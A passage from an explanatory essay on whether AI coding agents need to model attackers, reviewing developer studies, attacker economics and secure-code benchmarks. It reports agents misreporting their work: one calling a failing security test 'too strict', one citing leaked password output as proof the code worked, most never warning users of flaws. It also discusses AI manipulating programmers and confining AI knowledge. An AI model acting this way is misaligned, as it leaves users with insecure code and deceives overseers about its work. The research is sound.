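These results weaken the third premise, since o3 persuaded people well despite being poor at inferring mental states it wasn't told about. Keeping attacker models out of a coding AI would not stop it from persuading people. But against the bot, which rhetoric couldn't sway, o3 succeeded about ten times as often when given a description of the target's mental states. A careful code reviewer who goes only by the facts may be more like the bot than like the volunteers.

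The evidence has limits. The researchers discarded 182 of the 413 role-playing games because the target's opening choice didn't fit the assigned preferences. They also say that o3 may have failed against the bot because of poor planning or memory. o3 dates from April 2025, so a current model might well do better at asking.

The whole argument is also weaker for today's coding AIs because they are language models that learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including crime novels, court reports and advice on office politics. Their knowledge was therefore not confined to code even before any security training. Kumar and Garrabrant note that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to acquire human models. Security training could still sharpen what existing coding AIs know about strategic people, or make them use it more often.

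### Dividing the work

If the problem is that one system both understands attackers and holds the keys, its owners could have a person or a separate tool write the threat model and leave the coding AI to implement it. For the thumbnail service, the instructions might look like this.

- The server may contact public addresses only, and must check again after every redirect.
- A visitor may receive a finished thumbnail or the words "no picture found", and nothing else.
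- A download stops at 20 megabytes.

An AI that knew nothing of attackers could follow these rules, and ordinary tests could check most of them. But the rules don't prevent every leak, because the delay before "no picture found" can still reveal which internal machines exist. A coder with some idea of attackers might notice this while writing the code and ask about it, but one without it would follow the instructions exactly and leave the leak.

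Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that such a split can work, though their second agent models users instead of attackers. Their coding agent consults the second agent when it needs to know what the user wants and otherwise works on the code, which they say keeps long histories from distracting it. The split separates memory and attention more than knowledge, since the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, filled both roles in the best results.

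A stricter separation is an old idea. *Behaviorist genie*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses an AI whose builders forbid it to model minds in much detail, partly so that it can't manipulate its programmers. In one design, the AI detects when a problem is about to require modelling a mind and hands it to a special class of permitted models. A model of a worst-case adversary would be a natural candidate for that class. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the related problem of epistemic exclusion, which is how to build an AI that never learns about a chosen subject. Nobody has a reliable way to build either kind of AI, and a model already trained on human writing would have to be made to forget the excluded subject.

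The split also moves the understanding of attackers rather than removing it. If an AI writes the threat model, that AI is the unconfined one, but it needs no tools, passwords or access to the company's network, because it only produces a page of instructions that a person can read. The agent with the access gets the instructions without the reasoning about criminals. This may do a good deal to confine what the AIs can do, though not what they know. But somebody has to set it up, and a customer who asks for a complete shop by Friday will probably send a single request to a single AI.

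### What evidence would count

There are better reasons than human models for the argument's conclusion that security skill is inherently less confined, and they don't depend on the AI understanding people. An AI that knows about security holes can open them as well as close them, and one that has to think about deception gives its overseers more false alarms.

The opposing view is that security skill is no less confined than good functional coding. A good programmer already asks which strange input will crash the program, and an attacker starts from the same question. A good programmer also has to understand what users want. On this view, secure coding mostly takes extra care, and an AI good enough to write large programs would have most of the dangerous skill anyway.

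A third position is that security skill can be divided, so that people or separate tools supply the threat model and the coding AI stays about as confined as before.

An experiment could help to separate these views. Researchers would train two copies of one language model, the first on programming tasks with functional tests and the second on the same tasks with attack tests added. They would then test the first copy both alone and with a threat model written by someone else. For each arrangement they would measure the joint pass rate, the share of tasks on which the code passes both the functional and the security tests. They would also measure how well each copy attacks systems, how well it works out what an opponent is thinking, and how often it goes beyond its instructions.

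| View | Joint pass rate | Attack, mind-reading and straying |
|---|---|---|
| Security skill is inherently less confined | The security-trained copy is best, even when the other has a written threat model | The security-trained copy scores clearly higher |
| It is no less confined than functional coding | Much of the security gain comes with better coding in general | Both copies change by about the same amount |
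| It can be divided | The functional copy with a written threat model does about as well as the security-trained one | The functional copy scores lower, and the threat model doesn't change that |

The answers could differ between columns, and among the three measures in the last column. Security training might make an AI better at attack without changing its grasp of other minds or its obedience. It would then be less confined only in skill, and limiting its access would make more sense than keeping it ignorant of people. Researchers would also have to match the copies for general ability, since a better programmer is likely to be a better attacker whatever its training.

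Looking inside the AI would test the first two premises more directly. If researchers could find a representation of attackers' beliefs and switch it off, and the code then became less secure but still worked, the AI must have been using a human model to write secure code. If nothing changed, it was relying on rules or a list of possible moves.

The choice of tasks could determine the experiment's result. Dividing the work will look easy on a task like the database query, where one sentence of instructions contains the whole answer. The shop with refunds, gift orders and messages between strangers is a much harder test, because whoever writes its threat model has to foresee the abuses that the coder won't.

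## What studies of developers and real attackers show

Researchers have run a simpler version of that experiment on people. They give programmers a task that needs security, mention security to only half of them, and examine the code they write. The task is usually password storage, which suits the experiment because it has a well-known right answer, hashing each password with a deliberately slow function and a random salt.

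### One extra sentence

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues paid 20 computer science students in Bonn 100 euros each to spend a day finishing the registration page of an imaginary university social network. They asked ten to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. They scored the code from 0 to 7, with points for measures such as hashing, salting and repeating the hash enough times, and counted 6 as good industry practice.

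All ten students who had not been asked left the passwords unprotected. Seven of the ten who had been asked used a hash of some kind, and four of them reached 6 points.

Ignorance explains only part of this. In a pilot run, some students who had been told nothing about security finished the task, saw a question about password storage in the questionnaire, and went back to add it to their code, which they already knew how to do. Among the students whom the researchers did ask for secure storage, the one with the lowest self-rated security expertise (8 out of 28) scored 6 for security by using a ready-made bcrypt function, although the rest of that student's program didn't work. Another, with a self-rating of 19, used one round of a fast hash without a salt and scored 2.

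*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 40 students, 18 of them from the first round. Only two of the 20 unprompted students tried to protect the passwords, and both gave up. Of the 20 prompted students, 14 tried and 12 at least hashed them. The researchers asked the unprompted students why they hadn't protected the passwords. Eight had not known that hashing and salting mattered. Three said that getting the program to work was more important, and two said that security wasn't part of the task. Two believed that the passwords were safe although they had done nothing to protect them.

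Students in a laboratory study may store passwords insecurely only because they know that no real passwords are at stake. Of the 28 who did so, 15 said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers online to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site, and excluded one from the statistics because he suspected a study. Without a prompt about security, the freelancers did a little better than the students, but most still submitted code that left passwords unprotected. One who had not thought of security asked for another 20 euros to add it.

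The same research group later repeated the task with developers employed by German companies. These developers did better than the students and freelancers, but asking for security still made a significant difference.

The research above was done before programmers had ChatGPT, so Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, gave the task to 80 freelancers in 2024 and let them use any AI assistant. They told a quarter of the freelancers to use one, a quarter to store the passwords securely, and a quarter to do both, and gave the rest neither instruction. The table shows how many of them at least hashed the passwords in their first submission.

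| Who did the task | Not asked for security | Asked for security |
|---|---|---|
| 40 students, 2018 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 42 freelancers, 2019 | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| 80 freelancers, AI assistants allowed, 2026 | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

The assistants did little for people who weren't thinking about security. Participants told to use AI, with no mention of security, averaged 0.3 points out of 7 on their first submission, compared with 1.3 for those given no extra instructions (a difference that could easily be chance). In a smaller laboratory study of 21 students by Yardim and colleagues, one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords, and its answer recommended bcrypt along with several other changes. The student made every change except bcrypt.

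AI seems to have helped freelancers who were asked both to use it and to store passwords securely. All 13 who used an assistant hashed the passwords, while six of the seven who didn't use one left them unprotected. But those seven had ignored the instruction to use AI, so they may also have been more likely to ignore the instruction about security.

In the 2026 study, programmers wrote safer code when the specification included the sentence "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely." The sentence doesn't mention an attacker. It adds a rule from P, the owner's mostly unwritten policy, to S, the specification, where programmers look. This is good evidence that people write safer code when security is part of the job, but it doesn't show whether they need to think about attackers.

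### Where a thief would have helped

Some freelancers stored passwords insecurely even when asked for secure storage. Of the 13 prompted freelancers in the 2019 study who hashed the passwords at first, five used MD5 with no salt, and only five reached 6 points. One freelancer called MD5 "almost impossible to compromise", although it is an old, fast hash that a gaming card cracks easily. Eight freelancers used Base64, which only rewrites data in a different alphabet, so anyone can reverse it without a key. One of them explained that the clear password was no longer visible. Six used encryption that can be undone with a key, and almost all of them built the key from the website's name.

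Any of these people might have noticed the problem by picturing someone who has stolen the database and wants to read it. They wouldn't need to imagine that person in much detail. A worst-case adversary with the file, a graphics card and possibly a copy of the program would be enough.

A rule would also work, and a good tool works even better if people use it. In the 2018 study, every student who tried to protect the passwords with the Spring framework, which has a built-in bcrypt function, scored 6. Those who used a framework without one scored from 2 to 6, though with so few students the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction. None of the ten unprompted students using Spring used its bcrypt function, because they had to think of switching it on.

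A trivial problem can lead to insecure code despite a request for security and a good tool. In the 2026 laboratory study, ChatGPT gave one student a correct bcrypt solution, but the student couldn't get the library to load. The student then told ChatGPT that adding libraries was impossible and asked again how to hash a password. The second answer used a fast hash without a salt, and the student put it straight into the program.

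None of these experiments compared a group given only the plain request with a group also told who steals password files and what the thieves do with them. That comparison would be cheap to run and would test the claim that attacker models improve code.

### Slips, misunderstandings and defences nobody tried

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016) describes a contest that is closer to ordinary work than storing passwords, which is one small task with a textbook answer. Small teams write a program to a specification that includes security goals. Other teams then look for defects and must prove each one with a test case. Builders lose points for each defect, and more for security defects, but can win points back by showing that several reports concern the same bug. The contest therefore tests building and attacking separately, though often the same people do both.

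In the longer *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2019) analysed contests with 156 teams. Teams that had also built a successful program were significantly better at finding security bugs in other teams' programs. This fits the view that attacking and building programs draw on much the same knowledge, but it doesn't show that either skill produces the other, because the teams had signed up for both tasks and good programmers may just be good at both. Language also seems to have mattered a great deal. Programs in other statically typed languages were about eleven times less likely to have a security flaw than programs in C and C++, though the teams chose their own languages, so some of the difference may come from the teams themselves.

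*Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make* by Votipka, Fulton and colleagues (2020) is the most useful analysis for judging what attention to attackers could fix. They spent six months examining 94 programs from the contest and sorted the vulnerabilities by cause. Some were slips, where a team knew what to do but made an error in doing it. Others were misunderstandings, such as choosing a weak method or using a sound one wrongly. In other cases, the team had never attempted the defence.

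Slips were the least common, appearing in only 21 per cent of the programs, while 78 per cent had a vulnerability that came from not understanding a security concept.

How much a model of the attacker would help depends on the kind of mistake. It can't prevent a slip, which calls for a test, a second reader or a compiler that rejects the code. It helps somewhat with a misunderstanding, as with the freelancers and MD5, though a good library helps more. It should help most where nobody tried a defence, because the specification often implied the need for one without stating it. A team that encrypts its messages to a bank may not realise that someone could record a genuine message and send it again, which is called replay. Replay is one of the moves allowed to Dolev and Yao's attacker, who controls the network, so anybody who goes through those moves will come across it.

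The contest's teams knew that rivals would attack their programs and that they would lose points for it. This gave them a stronger reason to think about attackers than most programmers have, yet most teams still misunderstood something, so a lack of motivation evidently doesn't explain these mistakes. Most participants had some security education, and they worked for only a few weeks and had no customers, so the proportions may differ in a company.

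### Threat modelling as people do it

*A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) provides better evidence on deliberate threat modelling. In the study, 57 master's students applied STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, to a diagram of a system. They found an average of 1.8 valid threats an hour. About 81 per cent of the threats they listed were correct, but they found only about 36 per cent of the threats present.

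For a system with 50 real threats, that means they would list about 22, of which 18 are real and 4 are not, and miss 32 real ones. It would take them ten hours.

Whether this is good depends on what the team would have done otherwise. An unprompted student thinks of no threats, so finding eighteen is a large improvement. But a team that takes the finished checklist as proof of coverage would overlook most of its problems. The participants were beginners, and an experienced analyst may well miss fewer threats. The study counted threats identified on paper, and identifying a threat improves security only if developers then address it in the code.

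In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018) describe how they taught a formal threat modelling method to 25 people at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computers against real attackers. The method, centre of gravity analysis, comes from military planning. Staff work out what their organisation most depends on, then how an opponent could take it away.

Thirty days later, 20 of the 25 participants were using the method in their daily work without reminders. After 120 days, defences that the participants had designed had blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the takeover of five privileged accounts, and led to the repair of three vulnerabilities in public-facing servers.

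The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those attempts the city would have stopped anyway, or how many would have caused harm. I would not put much weight on the number 541, because a single automated scanner can produce plenty of attempts. It is more persuasive that 20 out of 25 people kept using the method, since busy people rarely stick with one they find useless.

However, these participants were choosing which accounts to protect, what to monitor and what to repair, rather than writing programs. Attack trees are meant for these decisions, and modelling the attacker was always most likely to help with them.

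### Most possible attacks never happen

If attackers behaved like the worst-case adversary, nearly everyone online would already have lost their money. Florêncio and Herley (2011) start from this puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* Most internet users do something careless, and most come to no harm in any given year. Their answer is that an attacker who goes after people in bulk has to make a profit on average. With p for the share of people an attack works on, G for the gain from each success and c for the cost of trying one person, the attack pays only if

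p × G > c

Their example is a bank customer whose account can be opened with their dog's name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this works on one customer in 500 and yields $100 each time. The attacker then earns an average of 20 cents per customer tried, but finding out a stranger's dog's name costs more than that. So almost nobody exploits this weakness, even though it is real.

This doesn't protect anyone from a former partner, for whom c is zero.

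Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2022) apply similar reasoning to software in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. Writing a reliable exploit is expensive, but using it on one more machine costs very little. An attacker who already has a working exploit therefore gains from a new one only the machines that the old one can't reach. If a new exploit would add 20,000 machines worth 50 cents each, it would bring in $10,000, so a sensible attacker wouldn't spend $50,000 to write it.

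The model predicts that mass attackers will usually exploit just one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer the easy ones, and be slow to take up new ones. Allodi and colleagues found all three patterns in data on about two million attack signatures. The data cover mass attacks, so they provide little evidence about how a government would attack a single target.

Attackers exploit only a small share of vulnerabilities. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2020), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues found evidence of exploitation for about one in twenty of the vulnerabilities published between 2009 and 2018. VulnCheck, a company that sells exploitation data, counted 884 vulnerabilities first reported as exploited in 2025, when about 48,000 new ones were published. These figures are minimums because undetected intrusions go unreported.

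By VulnCheck's count, attackers had exploited about 29 per cent of those 884 vulnerabilities on or before the day of publication, up from about 24 per cent the year before. The figures contradict the work-averse model less than they seem to, because they leave out the great majority of vulnerabilities, which nobody exploited. But a defender who relied on attackers being slow would have been too late for more than a quarter of the exploited ones.

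### When the work gets cheap

Both models depend on human effort being expensive, and AI systems such as Palo Alto Networks' NOVA are making the search for flaws cheap. Writing a reliable exploit is a separate task from finding a flaw, but if the exploit in the example cost $500 instead of $50,000, the 20,000 extra machines would be well worth having. The dog's name would also be worth finding if a program could read a stranger's public posts for a couple of cents.

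The inequality still holds in this world, but with different numbers. Attackers would still choose what pays, and somebody would still have to turn stolen access into money without getting caught, which AI may not make much cheaper. But attackers' habits that follow from the old costs, such as preferring old exploits, would change. A defender who had learned those habits without the reasons for them would be poorly prepared.

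A behavioural model of attackers is still the best tool available for deciding which flaws to fix first. A company with thousands of known flaws and time to repair a few hundred does far better by starting with those that attackers are using than by fixing them in order of theoretical severity. It can also revise the order every week as attackers' incentives change.

Code is harder to revise. A programmer who leaves the redirect check out of the thumbnail service because no attacker would go to the trouble is assuming that the attack will remain too much trouble for as long as the service runs. Nothing in the developer studies suggests that programmers need such assumptions to write safe code, and they have good reason to avoid them because attacks are becoming easier.

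## What coding models secure and what they leave open

Most of the freelancers who stored passwords left them unprotected unless somebody asked for security. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six AI coding agents. They told the agents what a piece of software should do without mentioning security, then attacked the code. Most of the code worked, but even the best agent's code was both working and secure on only a quarter of the tasks.

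### How the benchmark works

Wu and colleagues started from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from the public record and 35 that security experts recreated from flaws in their own companies' Java code. For each vulnerability, the researchers had the project with the flaw, the repair, and an attack that worked before the repair and failed after it.

They then removed the code around the flaw and had an agent rewrite it. They removed code at three sizes (the affected function, the whole file, or a large part of the project, up to 8,000 lines), which gave 450 tasks. On average, the agent had to replace 155 lines for a function and 4,120 for a large part of the project.

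Writing the instructions was difficult because describing the flawed code faithfully would mean telling the agent to reintroduce the flaw, while describing the repaired code would give away the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore required every clause to be true of both versions. In one scenario, a service connects disks by running a system command. The vulnerability was in how the program launched that command, so the instructions specify the command but not how to launch it.

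The agents could read, build and test the project, but they had no internet access and never saw the tests that graded them. One set of tests checked that the code worked, and the other attacked the running program. Many of the original security tests only searched the source code for certain words, so an agent could have passed them by writing a comment. The researchers replaced those tests and checked that the new ones rejected a decoy made of the vulnerable code with the repair pasted in as comments.

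Each agent tried each task once. The table shows how often each agent's code worked and how often it both worked and withstood the attacks (the joint pass rate). The last column comes from a second run in which the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code.

| Agent's model | Code works (%) | Joint pass rate (%) | Joint pass rate after a reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | not tested |
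| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | not tested |

Claude Fable 5 wrote 410 programs that worked, but 297 of them, or 72 per cent, were open to attack.

Success on one version of a task is a weak predictor of success on the others. Claude Fable 5 secured the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 12 per cent of the scenarios, and no other agent did better than 8 per cent. The agents also succeeded on different tasks. Of the 450 tasks, 198 were secured by at least one of the six agents, and 252 by none. Each agent had only one attempt per task, so some of that variation must be luck.

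These figures don't estimate how much AI-written code is vulnerable in general. Every task covers code where a programmer once made a security mistake, so the original code would score zero. Wu and colleagues also picked public cases with large repairs in large projects, which are probably harder than everyday work. But the security tests only cover attacks on the known flaw, so code that passed may have other vulnerabilities.

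One of the tested models, Qwen3.8-Max, also helped write the tests and instructions, and several of the researchers work on the team that makes it. It ranked in the middle, so these ties don't seem to have helped it much.

### From missing checks to missing rules

Some kinds of flaw were much easier for the agents than others. This table pools all six agents, and its descriptions of the defences are simplified.

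| Weakness family | What the defence has to do | Scenarios | Joint pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Check sizes, empty values and freed memory | 24 | 34.3 |
| Path and file handling | Keep file operations within the permitted folders | 24 | 24.3 |
| Injection | Keep data apart from commands | 40 | 23.9 |
| Deserialisation | Refuse harmful objects in uploaded data | 7 | 19.0 |
| Access control | Check who may do this | 24 | 18.3 |
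| Input validation and limits | Decide which inputs to reject | 16 | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Decide which addresses the server may fetch | 7 | 2.4 |
| Information exposure | Decide which data to withhold | 8 | 0.7 |

A case from libheif, a library for reading image files, shows why coding models do best on memory safety. An image in such a file can refer to another image, and the program has to follow the references until it reaches a real picture. The vulnerable code assumed that there was always a reference to follow, but a malicious file can leave it out. Qwen3.8-Max wrote a loop that stops when the list of references is empty. It didn't discuss malicious files in its working notes, and programmers normally write loops that way. Five of the six agents included a check like this. GPT-5.6 Sol took the first reference without checking that there was one, much as the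 original code did, and its program crashed.

The service that connects disks belongs to the injection family. Four of the six agents gave the operating system the command and its arguments as a list, so that nothing in an argument could run as a command, as with a parameterised query. The other two joined everything into one line of text, which let an attacker add their own command. All six versions passed the functional tests.

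Kimi-K3 failed on a service that imports a company's settings from an uploaded archive. It wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a flaw that would have made a corrupt archive look like a successful import, but it tested damaged files and not malicious ones. It read the settings with a parser whose default mode will create almost any object the file names, and the graders' malicious archives used this to write files on the server. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe mode.

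SSRF, the flaw in the thumbnail service, also occurred in LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own machines. Users can install a model by giving its address, and if the address begins with `file://`, the server reads from its own disk. All six agents wrote code that reads any file the address points to, including the server's list of user accounts and its private settings. The actual fix adds one condition, that the file must be inside the models folder. The instructions didn't mention this rule, and an agent couldn't find it by looking only at the function.

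The information-exposure case involved Syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software and whose users often publish the lists. The missing code was a nine-line structure with two fields, a key and a password. GLM-5.3 copied the way neighbouring structures labelled their fields, so the tool printed the password along with the rest of its configuration. The other five agents did the same. Claude Fable 5 even ran the program and reported the new section in the output as a sign that the code worked.

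Wu and colleagues conclude that current agents secure code "as a side effect of writing it well". Checking for an empty list is part of ordinary good programming, but deciding which files a server may send to an unknown user requires thinking about how people will use and attack the program. Wu and colleagues suspect that agents secure code this way because they are trained to pass functional tests.

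The order of the table fits that conclusion, but some details don't. Claude Fable 5 left a comment in the disk service explaining that it used a list "so stored fields cannot inject commands". The comment refers to an attack, so the protection was not just a by-product of tidy code. Within the injection family, the agents secured 35 per cent of the operating-system cases but only 5 per cent of the cases where an attacker's text could run as program code, although both defences concern the code being written.

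The two lowest pass rates rest on few cases. For SSRF, three of 126 attempts passed, across seven scenarios. For information exposure, one of 144 attempts passed, across eight scenarios. Attempts at the same scenario aren't independent, so different scenarios could easily have given somewhat higher rates. It is fairly safe to conclude that the agents do badly on these tasks, since both families had the lowest pass rates for every model, but the benchmark can't show exactly how badly.

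### One more sentence

The reminder in the second run was to make the code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". It raised the joint pass rate by 15 to 21 points for three of the four agents that had it. GPT-5.6 Sol gained most, and the share of its working programs that were secure rose from 28 to 53 per cent. The share of programs that worked fell by at most about three points and rose slightly for two of the agents.

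The sentence doesn't name a flaw or describe an attacker, so it can't have taught the agents anything about either. They must therefore have been able to write much safer code than they did the first time. The freelancers reacted similarly to a request for security.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point from the reminder, which can't help much if a model lacks the necessary knowledge. Security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each agent and found that DeepSeek's had the largest gaps in basic defences, such as checks that were present but did nothing.

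With the reminder, the three other agents reached about 50 per cent on memory safety, file handling and deserialisation, but SSRF and information exposure stayed near the bottom. An agent told to be secure apparently looks for missing checks but doesn't consider whether a printed field is secret.

### Copying from the neighbours

GLM-5.3 printed the password because it followed the style of the surrounding code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of the insecurity in agents' code comes from such copying.

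Researchers took 20 flaws from CyberGym, a collection of known memory errors used to test AI systems' attacking skills, and cut out the affected code for an agent to rewrite. Each task had two versions with identical instructions. Similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check in one version but not in the other. The agents could look at that code but were not told to.

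All five models wrote safer code when similar code in the project was safe. The gap averaged 35 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91 per cent of attempts in the safe project and 42 per cent in the unsafe one. The surrounding code almost certainly caused the difference, since the researchers changed nothing else.

The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the surrounding code. In 96 other tasks, they wrote a new web service in a project that already contained finished, unrelated services. Unsafe existing services lowered the joint pass rate by 3.4 points on average compared with an empty project, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. The agents mostly repeated flaws that could occur in the new service. Services with other kinds of flaws made little consistent difference.

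Sun and colleagues counted code in the C and C++ tasks as working if it compiled, a much weaker condition than passing functional tests. They also chose projects that had similar code to copy, and edited that code to make it mostly safe or mostly unsafe, whereas a real project usually contains a mixture. The 35-point difference is therefore close to the largest that surrounding code could make, and the difference in everyday work is probably smaller.

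They then changed the instructions. Telling an agent to follow the project's style widened the gap between safe and unsafe projects for every model. A warning not to copy bugs and a general request to follow good security practice each narrowed the gap but did not close it. With the general request, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw every time in the safe project and 68 per cent of the time in the unsafe one. In the web-service tasks, the warning also reduced the benefit of safe neighbouring code. It seems to have made agents rely less on all existing code, rather than copy only the good parts.

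After an agent had written a vulnerable program, the researchers asked it to review its work for bugs, without mentioning security. The three models they asked identified the specific flaw 69.9 per cent of the time on average. In a separate copy of the conversation, the researchers asked why the agent had written the code that way, and in 76.5 per cent of cases it answered that it had followed another piece of code with a similar flaw.

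A language model's explanation of its own choice isn't always reliable, but the experiment with safe and unsafe projects supports this one. The review result needs more caution because the researchers asked only about vulnerable code. The 69.9 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often the agents would report flaws in sound code, and an agent that raised many false alarms would be less useful than that figure suggests.

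In their closing messages, the agents seldom warned the user about flaws in their programs. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8 per cent of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 for 5.9 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GLM-5.3 never did.

### Whether newer models do better

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) examines change over time by testing 32 models from seven families on CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks. Each task is one function with a comment describing what it should do. As in the Last Secure Code Benchmark, the prompts don't mention security and the tests include an attack. Each model tried every task 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total.

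The researchers measured the gap between the share of a model's programs that work and the share that both work and are secure. If 90 per cent work and 70 per cent both work and are secure, the gap is 20 points. For the newest large model in each family, the gap ranged from 13 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and no family has closed it.

Newer models write safer code. In every family, the newest large model had a higher joint pass rate than the oldest. For OpenAI, the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure shrank from 30 points with GPT-4o to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol, although GPT-5, in between, had a slightly smaller gap. Google's gap barely changed. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of working programs rose from 69 to 94 per cent, and the joint pass rate rose by about the same amount. A programmer who uses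 one of Google's newer models is therefore much more likely to get a secure program, but about as likely as before to get one that works but isn't secure.

The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse than their predecessors on one task that involves searching a text. Older models wrote code that looked for the user's exact words. The newer models' code treated the search term as a pattern, which is more powerful, but an attacker can stall the program with a pattern that takes an enormous time to match.

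SSRF was the clearest improvement in this study, with every model family getting better at it. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the apparent conflict with the 2.4 per cent in the Last Secure Code Benchmark. In CWEval the agent writes one function, so it is easy to see that the code fetches an address, whereas in LocalAI the fetch was one branch of a job spread over seven files. CWEval is also older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data, and it tests some weaknesses with only one or two tasks. The improvement may therefore reflect better handling of a textbook example.

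Nearly every model failed on two weaknesses. One is log injection, in which a visitor types a line break followed by a fake entry, and the program copies both into its log. The other uses the same trick to add lines to the headers of a web page. Removing line breaks fixes both, a single step that requires no knowledge of what the owner wants.

That counts against the idea that agents secure whatever a local check can secure. A simpler explanation is that they write the checks that human programmers usually write. Most programmers test for an empty list, but few sanitize a message before logging it. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 105 flaws from 30 Java projects, and 56 per cent of them are log injection.

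The security of generated code also depends on the programming language and its libraries. In tasks that required verifying a signed login token, 73 per cent of working programs in Go and 71 per cent in C were insecure because they accepted more kinds of signature than they should. Only 4 per cent were insecure in Python, whose library will not read a token until the programmer names the algorithm. With YAML files, the format in Kimi-K3's settings archive, 80 per cent of working Python programs were insecure, against none in JavaScript, although the same models wrote both. The JavaScript parser is safe by default, which protects its users, including AI models, even if they don't think about attackers.

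### Supplying the missing advice

If agents leave out checks they could have written, someone could tell them which checks to write, but the results depend heavily on how they are told.

Wang and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 two kinds of help with their Java tasks. One was extra code from the same project, retrieved in three ways, and the other was a list of five general security principles. Retrieval improved functional correctness somewhat and did almost nothing for security. The principles helped some models and harmed others, often because the resulting code no longer compiled. Without help, every model's joint pass rate on the first attempt was below 6 per cent.

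These tasks were very hard, and the best model's code worked only 16 per cent of the time. With so few working programs, no advice could have changed the joint rate much. The researchers also judged security by running an automatic scanner and asking language models to remove its false alarms, rather than by attacking the code. Their results are better evidence that general principles can break code than that advice can't improve security.

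*MACGEN* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) obtained much better results by fitting the advice to the task. Its system divides the work among four agents.

1. A planner writes a step-by-step plan for what the code should do.
2. A coder writes a draft from the plan.
3. A security advisor reads the task, the plan and the draft, works out which kinds of weakness are likely, and looks them up in a library of official coding standards. It then writes guidelines for this particular task and checks that they don't conflict with what the code has to do.
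4. The coder writes the final version, and a reviewer checks separately whether it works and whether it follows the guidelines. The coder and reviewer may go round twice.

The agents pass each other finished documents instead of sharing one long conversation. Yu and colleagues found that when a functionality critic could read a security critic's comments, it started discussing security and missed a plain logic error.

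They compared the system with several earlier methods on the CWEval tasks. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Method | Code works (%) | Joint pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 80.7 | 50.4 |
| SecGuide, which retrieves security guidelines | 33.6 | 29.4 |
| CodeGuarder, which retrieves security knowledge | 71.4 | 54.6 |
| INDICT, in which two critics discuss the code | 62.2 | 56.3 |
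| RESCUE, which retrieves short, relevant guidelines | 78.2 | 67.2 |
| MACGen | 79.8 | 70.6 |

Retrieving guidelines lowered the score by 21 points with one method and raised it by 17 with another, so whether retrieval helps depends on the method. The methods that did well kept the code working. MACGen scored 19.6 points higher on average than a plain request across six models, and GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, gained the same amount as GPT-4o.

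The gain was about half as large on BaxBench, a 2025 set of tasks in which a model writes a complete web back end and the graders attack it. MACGen added 10 points there for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-4o-mini. Both models are old, and newer ones may need less help, since many now get much of the benefit from a one-sentence reminder.

The result also bears on whether one AI can write the threat model and another the code. MACGen divides the work in roughly this way, and its coder does better with the advisor's help. But the advisor works from catalogues of known weaknesses and published standards from bodies such as OWASP. Its instructions, as Yu and colleagues describe them, don't cover who the attackers are or what they want.

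### Why the holes stay open

The agents may leave security holes because they have no model of attackers, don't know what the owner wants, or don't use what they know. The evidence supports each explanation for some flaws.

A good deal of the insecure code comes from models not using what they already know. A reminder with no technical content roughly doubled the joint pass rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and nearly doubled it for GLM-5.3, and agents found most of their own memory errors when asked to review their code. Kimi-K3 sometimes found a security problem in its own tests but argued that "the test is too strict". An agent in that position needs a reason to stop and check its code rather than more knowledge about criminals.

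But unused knowledge of that sort can't easily account for the families at the bottom, because they stayed there after the reminder. Sun and colleagues' review question doesn't settle the matter either, since it concerned memory errors, which anyone would call bugs. A program that prints its whole configuration has no bug in that sense, because it does what the instructions require.

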